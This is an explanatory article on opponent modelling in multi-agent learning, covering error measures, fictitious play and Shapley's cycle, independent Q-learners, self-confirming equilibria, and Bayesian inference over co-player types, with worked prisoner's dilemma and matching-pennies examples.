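# Opponent modelling in multi-agent learning and the costs of wrong opponent models

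## What an opponent model is and how its errors are measured

In artificial intelligence and game theory, opponent modelling means predicting another agent and acting on the prediction. A poker program does this when it estimates how often its rival bluffs, and a self-driving car does it when it predicts whether the driver ahead is about to change lanes. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model broadly, as a function that takes part of an interaction's history and returns a prediction about some property of another agent. The word "opponent" comes from chess and similar games, where much of the early work took place, but the same methods apply to partners. "Co-player" is the neutral word for any other agent whose actions affect one's own payoff.

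An agent can have an opponent model without representing it explicitly. A learning program that treats everything outside itself as one unchanging environment in effect assumes that its co-players never change, and that assumption can be false just as an explicit forecast can. How much harm a false assumption does depends on the game and on what counts as harm.

### A repeated game between two learners

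The usual setting is a stochastic game, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, describe as follows. At each step the game is in some state. Every agent chooses an action, and the actions together determine both the reward that each agent gets and the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Each agent tries to make its discounted return as large as possible:

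R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. Multiplying R by (1 − γ) gives a weighted average reward per round, which is easier to compare with the payoffs of a single round. Learning means changing one's policy based on experience. When both agents learn, each agent's changes alter the problem the other is trying to solve.

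Two small games carry most of the theory. In the prisoner's dilemma each player either cooperates or defects (the row player's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In matching pennies each player shows one side of a coin. The row player, the matcher, wins when the sides agree, and the column player wins when they differ:

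| | Co-player shows heads | Co-player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In these repeated games, Foerster and colleagues let agents condition their actions on a state, which is the pair of actions from the previous round. A policy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. One such policy is tit-for-tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous action. Two tit-for-tat players earn −1 each per round, while two players who always defect earn −2 each.

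### Best responses and the value of a game

A best response is the policy that earns the most reward against a given co-player policy. If an agent knew for certain how its co-players would act, it could treat their behaviour as part of the environment and find a best response by solving an ordinary single-agent problem. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) starts from this observation, which also explains why so much effort goes into modelling co-players.

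If the co-player is known to play tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, a discounted average of −2γ per round. A player who always cooperates gets −1 per round, so cooperation is the best response whenever γ is above one half. At γ = 0.96, the value Foerster and colleagues use in their experiments, always cooperating yields −1 per round and always defecting yields −1.92.

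In a Nash equilibrium, each policy is a best response to the others. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect. Matching pennies also has only one, in which both players choose heads and tails with equal probability. The infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many, including mutual tit-for-tat and mutual defection, so an agent cannot tell from the rules alone which behaviour to expect.

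Matching pennies is also zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game, which is 0 for the matcher. A matcher who tosses a fair coin gets that value against anyone without needing an opponent model, but gets only 0 even against a co-player who shows heads nine times in ten. A policy's exploitation of an opponent is how much more than the value of the game it gets against that opponent, and exploiting an opponent requires some kind of model. The prisoner's dilemma has no value in this sense, since its equilibria give different payoffs.

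### Three measures of a wrong model

The most obvious measure is prediction error. Suppose a co-player shows heads with probability q and the agent's forecast is q̂. The squared error is (q̂ − q)², averaged over rounds. Computing it requires knowing q, which is possible when the co-player is a program whose probabilities the experimenter can read. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) measure this error in *Beyond Successful Play* with language models that play hide-and-seek, a game with the same structure as matching pennies. An experimenter who can see only the co-player's actions can use the Brier score, (q̂ − y)², where y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

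Payoff lost against the actual co-player is a different quantity. It is what the best action would have earned in expectation, given the true q, minus what the chosen action earned in expectation. (The technical name is expected regret.)

Exploitability concerns the worst co-player an agent could meet. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define it for a policy σ₁ in a zero-sum game whose value to player 1 is v₁:

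ex(σ₁) = max over σ₂ of ( v₁ − u₁(σ₁, σ₂) )

Here u₁(σ₁, σ₂) is player 1's expected payoff when player 1 uses σ₁ and the co-player uses σ₂. A policy's exploitability is the value of the game minus the policy's expected payoff against the worst-case opponent. A policy is epsilon-safe if its exploitability is at most epsilon.

All of these can differ even in matching pennies. If the matcher shows heads with probability p and the co-player with probability q, the matcher earns (2p − 1)(2q − 1) per round on average. Suppose the matcher believes that the co-player shows heads 60% of the time, but the true rate is 90%. It plays heads and earns 0.8, the same as a perfect forecaster would have earned. Another matcher believes the rate is 55% when it is 45%. Its forecast is much closer but on the wrong side of one half, so it plays heads and earns −0.1, where tails would have earned +0.1.

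| True rate of heads | Forecast | Squared error | Matcher plays | Earns per round | Payoff lost | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.09 | heads | +0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 45% | 55% | 0.01 | heads | −0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 90% | none | – | fair coin | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The forecast that loses money has one ninth the squared error of the other. Exploitability is the same for both forecasters because it depends only on the policy, and both play heads every round. A co-player who switched to tails would win 1 per round from either. The coin-tosser in the last row cannot be exploited, but it gives up everything it could have won.

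The expected Brier score is the squared error plus q(1 − q), a term that reflects only the co-player's own randomness. Using the Brier score reverses the ranking of the two forecasters, with 0.18 for the first and about 0.26 for the second (lower is better). But even a perfect forecast of the 45% player would score about 0.25. A bad Brier score may therefore result from a bad model or just an erratic co-player, so comparing scores across different co-players can be misleading.

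Xie and colleagues point out that in a two-action game like this one, every forecast on the same side of one half leads to the same best response, so play can improve while the forecast stays poor. They observed this when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, on examples of good moves. Its payoffs rose in both roles against an opponent that itself models a learner, but its forecasts on recorded games were still worse than always answering one half, with a squared error of 0.131 against 0.052. The forecast test used only six short histories and a different answer format from live play, so the exact sizes deserve little weight, though the direction is as expected.

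Payoff lost is also an imperfect measure of an opponent model, because an agent may forecast well and then fail to act on the forecast. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested for this in three open-weight language models playing repeated two-action games against co-players who chose their actions with fixed odds. They trained linear probes to read an estimate of those odds from the network's internal activations. The best response to that estimate would have earned more than the language model's own play in about 95% of games. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the odds. The network may not actually hold the belief that a probe extracts from it. Still, the comparison suggests separating what the agent would lose by best-responding to its own estimate, which is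 the only part due to the opponent model, from what it additionally loses by playing something else.

The same inaccuracy can also harm some agents more than others. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020) reports tests of two planning algorithms in a simplified war game, varying how well the opponent model matched the real opponent. One planner evolves whole sequences of moves by trial and selection. Its benefit from the model shrank quickly as accuracy dropped, until it could do better by assuming that the opponent never acts. The other, Monte Carlo tree search, samples possible continuations of the game and usually still benefited from a quite inaccurate model.

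The matching-pennies calculations all assume a co-player whose odds do not depend on what the agent does. When they do depend on it, both prediction error and round-by-round regret can miss a model's mistake entirely. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays 1 more than cooperating whatever the co-player does in the same round, so no forecast of the next action changes the best one-round reply. A constant defector therefore has zero round-by-round regret, yet against tit-for-tat it loses 0.92 per round over the whole game (with γ = 0.96). Its forecasts may also look excellent. An agent that believes its co-player always defects will defect, and will then see defection in every round after the first because its own defection causes it. Its model is wrong about how the co-player would respond to cooperation, but the agent never cooperates and so never observes the error.

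*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that a language model misidentified its opponent in almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat. The model learned to reciprocate and cooperated when it identified the opponent correctly, but performed worse when it didn't. Against some other opponents, poor identification made no difference.

### What a model can be about

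It matters which property of the co-player a model predicts, as well as how accurately. The most common choice is the next action, which is enough for one round of matching pennies. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts rock-paper-scissors, where only the next action matters, with chess, where a player has to think about positions many moves ahead. The paper's agent predicts the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states of the game and the agent's own future rewards, and learns how much weight to give each prediction. Every agent restricted to just one of these predictions did poorly in at least one of the four test environments. All of the opponents had fixed policies, however, so the experiments don't cover how a co-player changes.

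A model can instead predict the co-player's goal. This helps when the goal explains a long run of actions and the agent could not otherwise see it. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) had two agents compete for food on a small grid where each saw only its surroundings, and gave one of them a module that predicts where the other is heading. When food was scattered and the agents could not see far, the module helped its agent collect an extra 0.64 pieces per game against a food-seeking opponent, in the settings where ordinary training also worked. An even split would give each side 3.5 pieces. On a map with plenty of food close together, the module added little, since losing one piece matters less when another is nearby.

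An opponent model can also describe the co-player's type. The agent starts with a list of candidate policies, such as "always defects" and "tit-for-tat", and updates its belief about which one the co-player is using as it observes actions. This can work very quickly when the true policy, or something near it, is on the list. Albrecht and Stone warn that otherwise the predictions can be wrong, and the agent cannot tell from its beliefs that the list is at fault.

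If the co-player learns, a model may also have to cover its learning rule, meaning how its policy will change in response to what happens. Learning-aware agents rely on a model of this kind. The current policy does not determine the learning rule. Xie and colleagues constructed pairs of simulated opponents that had the same action probabilities at a given moment but updated differently afterwards, so even a perfect forecast of the next action would not have told them apart.

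The co-player may also have a model of the agent that is modelling it. Some of the hide-and-seek opponents of Xie and colleagues choose their action by forecasting what the language model will do, and the more elaborate ones treat it as a learner that makes forecasts too. Predicting these opponents well requires estimating what they predict about the agent itself, and this regress ("I think that you think that I think") takes a lot of computation after a few steps. Sometimes this reasoning is unnecessary. Petran and Edelkamp also tested an opponent that follows the learner and tries to reach nearby food first. In the settings where both agents had trained well, the goal-predicting module gave no clear advantage against this opponent. The researchers attributed this to the opponent's target being the learner itself, whose destination did not need to be predicted.

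## Assuming that the co-player does not change

The simplest opponent model is a fixed set of odds, such as a 60% chance that the co-player shows heads in every round, regardless of what happened before. Early modelling methods assumed fixed behaviour because, as Albrecht and Stone explain, tracking a changing co-player adds complexity. When two learners play each other, the assumption is false for both, since each keeps changing its policy in response to the other. How much this matters depends a great deal on the game. In some games, two players who both make this mistake still reach equilibrium.

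### Fictitious play

George Brown suggested the classic version, fictitious play, in 1949 as a way of solving games. In each round, each player counts how often the co-player has chosen each action so far, treats those frequencies as the co-player's policy, and plays the action that earns the most against that policy. A player that has seen seven heads and three tails acts as if the co-player will choose heads with 70% probability.

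Suppose both players in matching pennies best-respond to the frequencies of each other's past actions. Both start with heads, and each sticks with its current action when two actions look equally good. The column player wants to differ from the matcher, so it switches to tails in round 2. The matcher switches to tails in round 4, once it has seen more tails than heads. The column player keeps playing tails because its record of the matcher still contains at least as many heads as tails, and it loses four rounds in a row before it switches. The pair of actions stays the same for runs of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and so on rounds. Neither player randomises, but each one's overall frequency of heads approaches one half, as in the equilibrium.

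Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved a general result of this kind for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Take the frequencies with which player 1 has used its actions over t rounds and treat them as a policy. Let L(t) be what that policy earns against its worst opponent, and let M(t) be the most that player 1 could earn against player 2's frequencies. The value of the game always lies between the two:

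L(t) ≤ v ≤ M(t)

Robinson showed that both bounds approach v, so the exploitability of each player's frequencies shrinks to zero. The proof is by induction on the size of the game. If some action is never a best response during a long stretch, the players are effectively playing a smaller game, for which the result already holds. If every action is a best response at some point during the stretch, the players' accumulated totals can differ by at most a fixed multiple of the stretch's length, and this difference becomes negligible when divided by a large number of rounds.

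The guarantee covers the frequencies and implies little about any single round. A rival who knew that the matcher was counting could work out its next action and win every time. Convergence can also be extremely slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error after t rounds shrinks like 1/√t, so that halving it takes four times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Pan's *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* disproves this with a game in which the row player gets 1 if both players pick the same one of n actions and 0 otherwise. With an unlucky way of breaking ties, the error may shrink only like t^(−1/n), so with ten actions, halving it would take about a thousand times as many rounds.

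### Shapley's cycle

Fictitious play also converges when two players have two actions each, whatever the payoffs, and some theorists conjectured that it would find an equilibrium in every game. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley refuted the conjecture in 1964 with a game that has three actions per player (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
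| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to choose the same action as the column player, who wants to choose the action one step ahead of the row player's. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses the three actions with equal probability and earns one third per round on average.

Let both start with action 1. The row player is earning 1 and stays. The column player has seen only row 1, against which column 3 is best, so it moves there. The row player keeps choosing row 1 until column 3 has become the most frequent column in its record, and then follows to row 3. Now column 2 is the better reply, so the column player eventually moves again, and the row player follows again. After six such runs they are back where they began. With the same rule for ties as before, the runs have these lengths:

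| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Shapley's game | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 19 | 29 | 44 |

In matching pennies, each run is two rounds longer than the last, so any single run's share of the history shrinks towards zero. In Shapley's game, the runs grow exponentially. For every round in which both players choose action 1, row 1 gains a point over row 3 in the row player's record. After the column player moves to column 3, each round reverses only one point of that gain, so the new run must last at least as long as the previous one. Shapley calculated that run lengths eventually grow by a factor of about 1.466 from one run to the next, which makes each full cycle almost ten times as long as the previous one. The latest run therefore makes up about a third of all rounds played by the time it ends,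 and the frequencies never converge.

Shapley proved that the cycle occurs in a class of games whose payoffs have a similar ordering, whatever the rule for ties, and also when the players move alternately. He suspected that fictitious play fails only in games with at least three actions per player and a mixture of coordination and competition. In *Fictitious play in 3x3 games*, Van Strien and Sparrow (2011) added an adjustable parameter to Shapley's game and proved that play can also be chaotic, with the players dithering between actions.

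The players do better in the cycle than in equilibrium. They never reach a cell where both get nothing, so one of them earns 1 in every round. In the long run, each player's average swings between about 0.41 and 0.59, always above the equilibrium payoff of one third. Either player could do even better with a correct model of the other. For example, a column player who knew that the row player was counting past moves could predict every move and earn 1 per round.

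People don't seem to drift this far. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports experiments in which fixed pairs repeatedly played one of two games with three actions each. Theory predicted that learning would be stable in one game and unstable in the other if the payoffs were high enough. Play cycled strongly, but average play was close to equilibrium in every condition. Forgetting may explain this. Shapley's runs lengthen because the players weight a move from a thousand rounds ago as heavily as the last one. If players had short memories, the runs would stop growing, and in a symmetric game like Shapley's they would then use the three actions equally often over each cycle.

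### Co-players as part of the environment

To use fictitious play, an agent has to see its co-player's actions and know the payoffs. An independent learner needs neither. It records only its own actions and rewards and treats everyone else as part of the environment. A simple form of Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate Q(a) of the average reward from each action a. After getting reward r it updates the estimate:

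Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a))

The learning rate λ sets how far one new reward moves the estimate. For a single agent, the estimates converge to the true averages if the agent keeps trying every action and λ shrinks so that the sum of all the λ's is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The infinite sum lets the estimate recover from any bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of noise shrink to zero.

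All this assumes that each action's true average reward stays fixed, a property called stationarity. In matching pennies, the matcher's average reward for heads is 2q − 1, where q is the co-player's rate of heads. If the co-player is also learning, q changes, and so does the average being estimated.

Suppose the co-player shows heads 90% of the time for 1,000 rounds and then 10% of the time. If λ shrinks so that Q is the plain average of all past rewards, the matcher's estimate for heads stays positive for roughly another 1,000 rounds. During that time it plays heads and loses an average of 0.8 per round, while tails would have won 0.8. With λ fixed at 0.1, the estimate would typically turn negative after about seven rounds, but it would never settle, because each new reward keeps moving it. A learner that assumes a fixed environment therefore has to choose between adapting slowly and having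 estimates that keep fluctuating.

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) compared independent learners, which ignore their partner, with joint-action learners, which estimate a value for every combination of actions and predict the partner's next move from counts of its past moves, as in fictitious play. In the simplest test, two agents each got 10 if they picked the same one of two actions and nothing otherwise. If both choose at random, each action is worth 5 on average, so an independent learner has no reason to prefer either. But the agents increasingly favoured whichever action looked better, so small chance differences grew until they coordinated. Independent learners coordinated quickly, and joint-action learners did only somewhat better. The extra information made little difference because a joint-action learner reduces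 it to one expected value for each of its own actions, which is roughly what an independent learner estimates directly.

Claus and Boutilier also give a convergence result, with an informal argument for it, for repeated games in which all agents share the same reward. Both kinds of learner end up playing an equilibrium with probability approaching 1, provided that λ shrinks as above, every action always has some chance of being tried, and exploration gradually fades. The fading helps the independent learner because a partner that experiments less and less stays nearly fixed for long enough that the learner can find the best reply. Treating the partner as fixed is wrong early in training and becomes more accurate later. Claus and Boutilier warn that the result may be of little practical use in complicated games, because each change in behaviour takes longer once exploration has become rare.

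It also does not guarantee a good equilibrium. In another of their games, two agents have three actions each. Both get 10 if they both choose the first action or both choose the third, and both get 2 if they both choose the second. If one chooses the first and the other the third, both receive a penalty, and every other combination gives 0. With a penalty of 100, an agent whose partner is still choosing at random gets −30 on average from the first or third action and about +0.67 from the second. Both agents therefore drift to the second action and almost certainly stay there, getting 2 instead of 10. Their estimates were correct for a partner choosing at random, but neither agent is still doing so by the time they settle.

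A joint-action learner at least has the information to notice the missed payoff of 10, since it stores a value for each combination of actions. Claus and Boutilier made such agents explore more optimistically. Each agent judged an action by the best result it could bring, weighted by how likely the partner seemed to play the action needed for that result. In preliminary tests, these agents reached one of the best equilibria every time.

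### Learning faster when losing

Another remedy keeps the assumption of a fixed co-player and varies the speed of learning. Agents that learn by gradient ascent change their policy a little in whatever direction would raise their payoff if the co-player did not change. In matching pennies, the matcher shows heads more often whenever the column player favours heads, while the column player shows heads less often whenever the matcher favours heads. With very small steps, the two policies forever circle the point where both players show heads half the time. Singh, Kearns and Mansour proved that, in games with two players and two actions each, the policies of such learners either converge to a Nash equilibrium or keep moving while the average payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium.

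Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, wanted the players' policies themselves to converge, but also wanted a learner to still be able to find a best response to a co-player that does not change. Earlier algorithms lacked one of these two properties. Bowling and Veloso's solution is for the learner to change its policy in small steps while winning and in large steps while losing. They named this method WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast") in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002).

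Matching pennies shows why this can work. A player counts as winning if it currently earns more than 0, which is what the fair coin would earn. The winner's steps always lead away from the fair coin, because it is trying to exploit the other player's bias further, while the loser's steps always lead back towards the fair coin. If both learn at the same speed, the two movements balance and the policies circle. If the loser learns faster, they spiral inwards. When the loser's steps are four times as large as the winner's, the distance from the fair coin halves with every quarter turn, in the limit of very small steps.

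Bowling and Veloso proved that WoLF converges in a restricted class of repeated matrix games when both players use it. For more general games and other kinds of co-player, they reported experiments. WoLF addresses the problem of policies that keep changing, so it doesn't help an agent that has quickly settled on the wrong one.

### An error that the data never correct

Suppose an agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma assumes that its co-player cooperates at a fixed rate, regardless of what the agent does. Within a round, defecting always gives the agent a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, so it defects whatever rate it estimates.

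Now let the co-player use tit-for-tat. The agent starts with a guess of 50% and afterwards uses the observed frequency:

| Round | Forecast of cooperation | Co-player does | Squared error | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | cooperates | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | defects | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 50% | defects | 0.25 | −2 |
| 11 | 10% | defects | 0.01 | −2 |
| 101 | 1% | defects | 0.0001 | −2 |

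By round 101 the forecasts are nearly perfect. Over the first 100 rounds the agent has earned an average of −1.98 per round, but it would have earned −1 by cooperating throughout. The agent is right to expect a fixed policy, because tit-for-tat never changes its rule. However, it wrongly assumes that this policy does not depend on its own behaviour, and more data of the same kind only make it more confident.

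Economists call the general situation a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines it by two conditions. Each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about the situations that actually arise. Beliefs about situations that never arise may be wrong, and no player ever observes anything that contradicts them. The agent that faces tit-for-tat is in this position from round two onwards, apart from the small error left over from round one.

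Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but a self-confirming equilibrium can also produce outcomes that no Nash equilibrium would. Two players who always defect are in Nash equilibrium, so someone who saw only the moves after round one could not tell whether the agent's co-player would never cooperate or was willing to and had been misjudged. It is surprisingly hard to state when false beliefs about unvisited situations leave the outcome unaffected. Levine and Fudenberg stated a theorem that a consistency requirement, together with other conditions on beliefs, guarantees a Nash outcome, but Kamada (2010) disproved it with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*.

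Random exploration can raise the agent's average payoff without teaching it anything useful. Suppose the agent cooperates at random in 10% of rounds. Each time it cooperates, it loses 1 immediately and gains 2 in the next round, when tit-for-tat cooperates in return, so its average payoff rises from −2 to −1.9. But the agent now estimates that its co-player cooperates 10% of the time, and defection still looks better by 1. An independent learner without memory does no better. It averages −2.8 for cooperation and −1.8 for defection, because the reward for cooperating arrives a round late, when the agent has usually gone back to defecting, and is credited to defection.

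Exploration works if the agent's model can represent what exploration reveals. An agent that records its own previous action will find, after a few experiments, that the co-player copies that action. With a discount factor of 0.96, switching permanently to cooperation then gives a discount-weighted average payoff of −1.08 per round, compared with −2 for continuing to defect. As before, cooperation is better only if the discount factor is above one half.

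Random experiments can also be too short. If the co-player cooperates only after two cooperative rounds in a row, an agent that tries cooperating at random in 1% of rounds will do so twice in a row only about once in 10,000 rounds. A co-player may also follow grim trigger, a policy that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. An agent that defects against it in round one will never see what it would have earned by cooperating from the start, however long it experiments.

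## Inferring a co-player's policy, goal or type from its behaviour

An agent that assumes its co-player chooses actions with fixed probabilities cannot represent tit-for-tat, however much it explores. It can do so if it instead keeps a list of candidate types, because a type may be any rule that turns the history of play into action probabilities, including a learning algorithm.

### Bayesian updating over candidate policies

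The agent starts with a prior probability for each candidate. After each round, it multiplies that probability by the likelihood, which is the probability that the candidate gave to the action the co-player actually took. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After t rounds, the posterior probability of candidate θ is

Pr(θ | history) = P(θ) × π_θ(a₁) × π_θ(a₂) × … × π_θ(a_t) / Z

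Here P(θ) is the prior, π_θ(a) is the probability that candidate θ assigned to action a in that round, given everything that happened before it, and Z is the sum of the numerator over all candidates.

Suppose that an agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma considers three kinds of co-player equally likely: one that always cooperates, one that plays tit-for-tat and one that always defects. Each of them slips in 10% of rounds and does the opposite of what its rule prescribes. The agent's beliefs might then develop like this:

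| Round | Agent | Co-player | Always cooperates | Tit-for-tat | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | – | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 47.4% | 47.4% | 5.3% |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 9.9% | 89.0% | 1.1% |

Two rounds make the constant defector very unlikely, but they don't distinguish tit-for-tat from the constant cooperator, since both would have cooperated each time. Round 3 does, because tit-for-tat responds to the agent's own defection in round 2 by defecting, while a constant cooperator would defect only by mistake.

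This changes what the agent should do. With a discount factor of 0.96, as before, defecting in every later round has the higher expected payoff after round 2, a discounted average of −1.00 per round against −1.24 for cooperating, because the agent assigns a probability of one half to a co-player that never retaliates. After round 3, cooperating has the higher expected payoff, at −1.22 against −1.58 for defecting.

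Those figures compare only two simple plans. A full Bayesian agent also considers how its beliefs will change as it plays. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses an algorithm that does this. For each action, the algorithm averages the payoff over the candidates and their predicted moves, then adds the discounted value of the best next action given the beliefs the agent would hold by then. This counts the value of the information that an experiment, such as the defection in round 2, would produce, so the agent doesn't need to explore at random as long as the co-player's actual behaviour is among the candidates. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of rounds the agent looks ahead, so in practice agents plan only a few rounds ahead or sample some of the futures.

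### What the beliefs get right

If the true policy is among the agent's candidates and has a positive prior probability w, the agent's predictions eventually become accurate. This is because the agent's forecast for any sequence of actions is a weighted average over its candidates, so it is at least w times the true probability of that sequence. This limits how wrong the forecasts can be over the whole game.

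The natural measure of error here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a co-player that shows heads with probability q and a forecast of p, it is

D(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution p and the agent's forecast q is zero when the two are equal. Otherwise, it gives the average rate at which evidence against the forecast accumulates. If the agent assigns prior probability w to the co-player's true policy, the expected divergence summed over all rounds is at most ln(1/w), however long the game lasts. With a prior of one in a thousand, the total is at most about 6.9. Forecasting 45% when the truth is 55% adds about 0.02 per round, so the agent could make an error of that size in at most about 340 rounds on average.

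Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a more general theorem in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). It requires only that a player give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the policies actually in use. This holds whenever the player's prior puts positive weight on the co-players' true policies, which Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth. Under this condition, the player's predictions of future play become arbitrarily accurate. If all players know their own payoffs and best-respond to such beliefs, their play also approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Albrecht and colleagues extended the prediction result to games with several states, for a single agent whose co-players' types stay fixed.

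An agent can predict a co-player accurately without having identified its type. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, the co-player is one of two types, both of which cooperate as long as the agent does. After the agent defects, one type switches to permanent defection with probability 10% and the other with probability 50%. An agent that always cooperates predicts both perfectly and never learns which it is facing. Even if it defects once and the co-player retaliates immediately, it can be at most 83% sure that it faces the harsher type. Both types would then defect permanently, so further play cannot change that probability.

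Multiplying likelihoods also fails when the co-player switches between types. Suppose one candidate type always plays A, the other always plays B, and the co-player picks one of them at random each round. Once both actions have occurred, each candidate has given probability zero to something that happened, and the formula divides zero by zero. Adding the likelihoods instead solves this case, and the agent correctly learns that each type occurs half the time. But if the co-player always plays A, and the candidates are "always A" and "A or B at random", the sums grow by 1 and 0.5 per round, so the agent's belief in the true type settles at two-thirds. Albrecht and colleagues proved that adding works if the candidates eventually stop randomising and stop choosing the same actions as each other.

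The choice of prior can affect payoffs long after the agent has identified its co-player's type. Albrecht and colleagues tested this in 78 two-player games where each player had two actions, always giving the agent ten candidate types that included the true one. The agent often found the true type within three to five rounds and usually in under twenty, yet different priors led to significantly different long-run payoffs, even in games of 10,000 rounds. The prior influenced the agent's opening moves, and the co-player adapted to them, which changed the course of play. Planning far enough ahead reduced the effect because the agent could see how to steer play back, but planning only somewhat further ahead sometimes increased it.

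One of the priors gave more weight to candidates against which the agent could get high payoffs. This consistently raised the agent's payoffs compared with weighting all candidates equally, while giving more weight to a random half of the candidates had no consistent effect. The researchers' explanation is that an optimistic prior makes the agent open as if its co-player were one of these high-payoff candidates, which works as planned if the guess is right, and the agent soon finds out if it is wrong.

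### When the true policy is not on the list

The guarantees disappear when no candidate is right, but the posterior still concentrates on one of them. Suppose a matcher in matching pennies considers only two hypotheses, that its co-player shows heads 45% of the time or 90% of the time, and the true rate is 55%. The divergence from the truth is 0.02 for the first hypothesis and 0.41 for the second. The log odds in favour of 45% grow on average by the difference, 0.39, each round, so after 20 rounds the odds are typically more than 2,000 to 1. The matcher therefore plays tails and loses 0.1 per round on average, whereas it would have won 0.1 per round by acting on the less accurate 90% hypothesis.

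The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that Bayesian beliefs in general concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth, whether or not those hypotheses are useful for choosing actions. In a game, what an agent observes also depends on its own behaviour, so a change of policy can change which hypothesis fits best. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo included this dependence in their 2016 concept of Berk-Nash equilibrium. Each player best-responds to its belief, which gives weight only to those of its hypotheses that come closest, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to what the player observes when everyone plays their equilibrium strategies.

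In a self-confirming equilibrium, by contrast, beliefs must be correct about the situations that arise. The agent that explored at random against tit-for-tat informally illustrates the difference. It assumes that its co-player cooperates at a fixed rate, but in its data the co-player cooperates exactly when the agent did so one round earlier. Its estimate of 10% is only the closest fixed rate, but the agent still best-responds to it.

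An agent can sometimes succeed even if its list of candidate policies omits the co-player's actual policy. Albrecht and colleagues describe a co-player that alternates between left and right, starting with left, and an agent that has to match the co-player's action once. If the agent's candidates are "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated", both are wrong about half the time, but the agent still succeeds by the second round. If its only candidate is "right, left, repeated", the agent chooses the wrong side in every round, but keeps expecting to succeed in the next because it has no other candidate to shift its belief to.

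The researchers also proved a sufficient condition for wrong candidates to do no harm. It concerns two versions of the game, one in which the agent knows the true types and one in which it relies on its own list. If the states of the two versions can be grouped so that corresponding groups have the same probabilities of leading to one another, the agent completes its task with the same probability and in the same time in both. Software can check this condition, but only if the user already knows the true types.

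Because the posterior only compares candidates with each other, Albrecht and colleagues proposed a separate statistical test for use during play. The agent uses its hypothesis to generate artificial action sequences for the co-player, then scores these and the real sequence by how well they fit the hypothesis. If the real sequence's score would be very unusual for one generated from the hypothesis, the agent rejects the hypothesis. It could then try another list of candidates or fall back on a cautious policy.

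The test was often close to 100% accurate when the co-players followed random sequences of action probabilities and did not react to the agent. It was much worse at rejecting false hypotheses about co-players that did react. One class of these co-players used decision trees that based their actions on the agent's last few moves. An agent with regular habits may trigger only some of the branches, and the test cannot detect a hypothesis that is wrong only about the others. Accuracy improved a lot when the agent chose its moves at random, although playing this way usually lowers its reward.

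### Two learners that model each other

A designer who knows the co-player might add more policies to the agent's list of candidates. This is much harder when the co-player is also a Bayesian learner with its own list, because its policy then depends on what it believes about the agent. Each learner's list has to contain the policy that the other learner reaches by reasoning with its own list.

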